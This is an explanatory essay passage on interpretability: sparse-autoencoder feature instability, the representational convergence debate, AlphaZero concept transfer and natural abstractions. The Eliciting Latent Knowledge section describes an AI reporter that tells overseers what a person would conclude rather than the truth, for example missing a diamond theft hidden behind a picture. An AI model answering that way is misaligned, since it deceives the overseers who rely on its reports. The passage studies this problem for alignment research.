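To count the features a near miss changes, we need a list of the network's features. Its individual units make a poor list because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that involves many units. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

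A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It has two parts:

- The encoder turns a vector from the original network into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. These numbers are the autoencoder's *latents*.
- The decoder has a fixed direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector.

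Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = (squared error of the rebuilt vector) + λ × (penalty for active latents)

The designer chooses λ, which controls how strongly training favours having few active latents. Some designs instead allow only a fixed number of active latents. Researchers work out what each latent represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. One might respond to percent signs, and another to adverbs of frequency such as "often".

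Ideally, a teacher could show the network both mug photographs, list the latents that changed and check whether only one did. This would require the autoencoder to find the network's real features rather than one of many possible lists of features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

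For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the autoencoders shared only 42% of about 32,000 latents. For the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30% of about 131,000. Across nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. A researcher with only one autoencoder could therefore miss a meaningful feature by chance.

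These figures compare autoencoders trained on the same network, so they show that autoencoders are an unreliable way to measure features, not that different networks have different features. The disagreement also depends on how the autoencoders are built and trained. Longer training increased the overlap, and more latents reduced it. Autoencoders with an older kind of penalty agreed more, and earlier studies of small autoencoders had found that over 90% of latents matched.

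Which features are on the list also depends on how long the list is. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one to describe a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours this second description, even though "blue square" is less basic than "blue" and "square".

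Whether near misses exist depends on which of the two lists is used. With six latents, changing a blue square to a blue circle turns one latent off and another on, while changing it to a red circle turns two off and two on. With nine latents, both changes turn one off and one on. Every coloured shape is then equally far from every other, much as all pairs of objects are equally similar in the ugly duckling theorem. A learner that counted changes in the longer list would have no reason to treat the blue circle as closer to the blue square than the red circle is.

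The decoder's directions still contain the information about colour and shape. Leask and colleagues recovered some information of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and its parts may not be basic either.

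Leask and colleagues also found that longer lists contained some new features as well as combinations of old ones. They concluded that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and suggested choosing a size that suits the task. They studied only two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and did not test very large autoencoders.

Features that always occur together are also hard to separate in trained networks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that only reconstructs the vectors can do so reliably without further assumptions.

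### Do capable networks converge?

The strongest reason for optimism is that networks may become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of the real world. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and a network trained to model enough of them should end up representing the world that produced them.

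They argue that each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so few remain for networks that succeed at many tasks. A larger network, whatever its design, is also more likely to be able to express the best of these.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than those that did badly. It then compared vision networks with language models trained only on text. For each picture in a set of captioned Wikipedia pictures, it found the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision network and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then measured how much the two groups overlapped. Better language models had more overlap with vision networks.

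However, the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of each picture's ten neighbours matched. Chance alone would give about 0.01 among 1,024 pictures, the number used in a later replication, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

They also describe several limits to their hypothesis. Two networks can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information, as when one has only touch and the other only sight. They had seen less convergence in robotics. A system built for one narrow task may do best with shortcuts that no other system uses. And researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, so some of the convergence may come from their choices rather than from the structure of the world.

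Researchers have since debated what converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks share nothing. One popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks' full tables of similarities between items. If the vectors are random numbers from a normal distribution, the expected score is roughly *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the number of entries in each vector divided by the number of items. Two unrelated networks with as many entries as items would score about 0.5, and with eight times as many, about 0.89. The effect is smaller for real vectors because their entries are correlated, but it still favours larger networks.

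A second problem is that deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which picture and recalculating the scores. They counted only agreement above the level of the shuffled data. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart they are.

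*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) agrees that distances converge much less, but argues that agreement about which items are related extends beyond close neighbours. It connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links and finds that more capable networks share more of these links. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that this measure mostly repeats the earlier one, because about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

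Shi and colleagues also question the correction. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its original direction. They think the studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength, and that whether networks converge on distances is still an open question.

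It is also unclear whether the trend continues in newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it does not, and that richer captions improve agreement only up to a point. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it does if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both find that vision and language models agree much less than two models of the same kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, saying that some of the apparent agreement may reflect accidental correlations.

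Even the most favourable of these results bears only indirectly on near-miss teaching. Two photographs that differ only in whether a mug is on its coaster should be close neighbours in almost any system. Two networks can both place the photographs close together but differ in which features separate them, or one network may barely separate them, as CLIP did with many of the image pairs described earlier. Even if the distances in two networks matched perfectly, their features could still be rotated relative to each other.

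*Back into Plato's Cave* also found that the overlap collapses when the set of pictures grows but the number of neighbours compared stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the test measuring finer differences, since a picture's ten nearest neighbours among a million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. They treat this as a reason not to read too much into the collapse. But near misses depend on very fine differences, so a teacher should care more about the larger-scale results.

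There is some evidence that different networks share individual features. Huh and colleagues cite a study that found "Rosetta neurons", units in several different vision networks that respond to the same patterns. This is closer to what a teacher needs, because a shared unit would give both networks the same axis, not just the same neighbours. The finding doesn't establish how many of the distinctions people care about have such a unit.

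### Teaching people a network's concepts

A network may also use concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters some such concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate.

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's vectors that distinguished between the line of play it chose and worse lines it had also considered. They therefore began with a kind of contrast, but drew it in the learner's vocabulary rather than a person's. They then kept only the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions.

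Four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This suggests that a person can learn a machine's concept from examples, without a word for it. But the grandmasters could see all the information they needed on the board, and years of study had given them a large vocabulary for describing positions. They may have learned new combinations of familiar features, or when to give more weight to features they usually ignored. The filter also removed concepts that were hard to teach, so the study gives little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. With only four participants, it is also hard to tell how much of their improvement came from practice or from getting used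 to AlphaZero's style.

In the 2025 position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words for each other's concepts. They added new words to a language model by training only the numbers that represent each word. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

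Such a word could help a teacher point to a feature that ordinary language mixes with others. If the robot had a word for its own measure of tidiness, the person could use it to say that she didn't mean tidiness. But people already understand length and variety. If a concept were new to people, somebody would still have to learn what the word for it means, probably from examples, and would face the same problem as the grandmasters.

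### When labels fit both the truth and a person's judgment

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They mention a classifier that learned to label pictures with snowy backgrounds as "wolf". They also warn that similar internal vectors do not guarantee that a network uses a concept as people do.

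Even if a network does represent the concept a person has in mind, we still have to find it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people use these predictions to choose actions that seem to keep the diamond safe.

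Some actions might produce reassuring footage even after a thief has taken the diamond, for example by letting the thief put a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have learned this in order to predict the footage. The people would like to ask it directly whether the diamond is still there.

They could train an extra part of the network, a *reporter*, to answer this question by showing it many labeled scenes. Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two kinds of reporter would fit the labels, one that translates what the system has worked out about the diamond and one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The table compares them in four cases.

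| What happens in the vault | Is the diamond there? | What a person concludes, and so the label | Reporter that gives the truth | Reporter that predicts the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| theft in plain view | no | no | no | no |
| theft, with a picture in front of the camera | no | **yes** | no | yes |
| no theft, but a picture of an empty stand in front of the camera | yes | **no** | yes | no |

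A teacher might try to settle the matter with a near miss. She shows the first case labelled "yes" and the second labelled "no", and the only difference she can see is that the diamond has gone. But her own conclusion about the diamond also changes between the two cases, which makes it an extra feature, much like the visible cork.

In the mug example, she could separate the two with a photograph of the coaster under a newspaper. The corresponding contrast here is between the first case, where the diamond is present, and the third, where it is gone. But she believes the diamond is there in both, so she labels both "yes", and the pair that should have corrected the reporter's mistake reinforces it.

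More near misses can't change this as long as every label is the person's judgment. A reporter that predicts that judgment perfectly makes no errors, while one that gives the truth makes an error whenever the person is wrong, so each additional example either leaves the two tied or favours the one that predicts the person. This holds even if the network has a clean feature for "the diamond is there" that matches the person's concept exactly. A shared vocabulary makes it possible to learn to report the truth, but the labels still don't favour doing so.

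Better evidence helps up to a point. The teacher could open the vault, or stage thefts so that she knows the truth, and then label the third case "no". This would rule out a reporter that predicts what someone would conclude from the footage alone. It would not rule out one that predicts what someone would conclude after opening the vault, and that reporter would still differ from one that reports the truth if a thief left a convincing fake. The teacher most needs the system's answer in cases where she can't find out the truth by any method.

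The choice may then depend on which reporter is easier for the network to learn. If the system represents the diamond in a simple way, reading that feature could be easier than modelling a person. If it predicts the footage by following atoms, or in terms that nobody has thought of, translating into human concepts could be harder. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring reporters that were simpler or needed less computation, among other ideas. For each idea, they could describe a possible system in which training would still produce the reporter that predicts the person. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples don't show that the wrong reporter is likely in practice.

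### Would other minds find the same abstractions?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for a more hopeful view, which he calls the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The exact positions of the molecules in a gas have almost no effect on anything far away or much later. A few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information that matters at those distances. Wentworth thinks most of the world is like this. Any system that has to predict things at a distance with limited resources would then use roughly the same summaries, including many everyday human concepts, such as "tree".

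This resembles the convergence hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, and it gives a physical reason for the kind of preference that philosophers attribute to natural properties. If it is right, a capable robot would probably have concepts of a mug and of one thing resting on another. The teacher would not have to build these features from contrasts, and one near miss might be enough to select between them.

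The hypothesis is more plausible for some goals than others. A mug stays in one piece and affects many things around it, so there are good reasons to represent it as a unit. "Tidy enough for my mother's visit" affects much less, and a system could predict most things well without that concept, which even people who use the same kitchen may not share.

Natural abstractions also don't solve the problem of the vault. People are part of the world too, and there is good reason to expect a system trained on their writing to represent what they would believe. "The diamond is there" and "a person would conclude that the diamond is there" could both be natural abstractions. The network would then have a clean feature for each, and the labels would still fit both.

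Existing evidence doesn't settle how far the hypothesis holds. We would expect the growing overlap between neighbours if Wentworth's view were right, but most of the networks learned from pictures and texts that people chose to produce, so the agreement may partly reflect human interests. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that larger vision networks did not match people better, which suggests otherwise, although their 2022 study covered older networks. The instability of sparse autoencoders is weak evidence either way, because it appears within a single network.

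Systems that learned with little human input would provide a better test. The natural abstraction view would gain support if networks trained on, say, radar or touch divided the world into the same objects as people do, and did so more often as they got better at prediction. Among the systems described here, AlphaZero comes closest to learning without human input, and Schut and colleagues found concepts in it that seemed to be missing from human play. However, chess is an artificial world, and the researchers were looking for unfamiliar concepts.

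Researchers could also test what near-miss teaching needs more directly, by having a person make many pairs of scenes that differ in one thing and counting how many features change in each of a series of increasingly capable networks. If the count usually fell towards one, single contrasts would become more reliable as systems improved. If it stayed high, or fell for things like mugs but not for things like tidiness, teachers would need many contrasts or a way to repair the features first. The main obstacle is that different autoencoders currently give different lists of features for the same network, so the count depends on which list is used.

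A test for the vault would need scenes in which the researchers know the truth but the labellers don't. The researchers could train a reporter on the labels and check its answers in the cases that fooled the labellers. Truthful answers would suggest that networks tend to favour the truth when both rules fit the training labels. They would be less reassuring about a system that could also fool the researchers.
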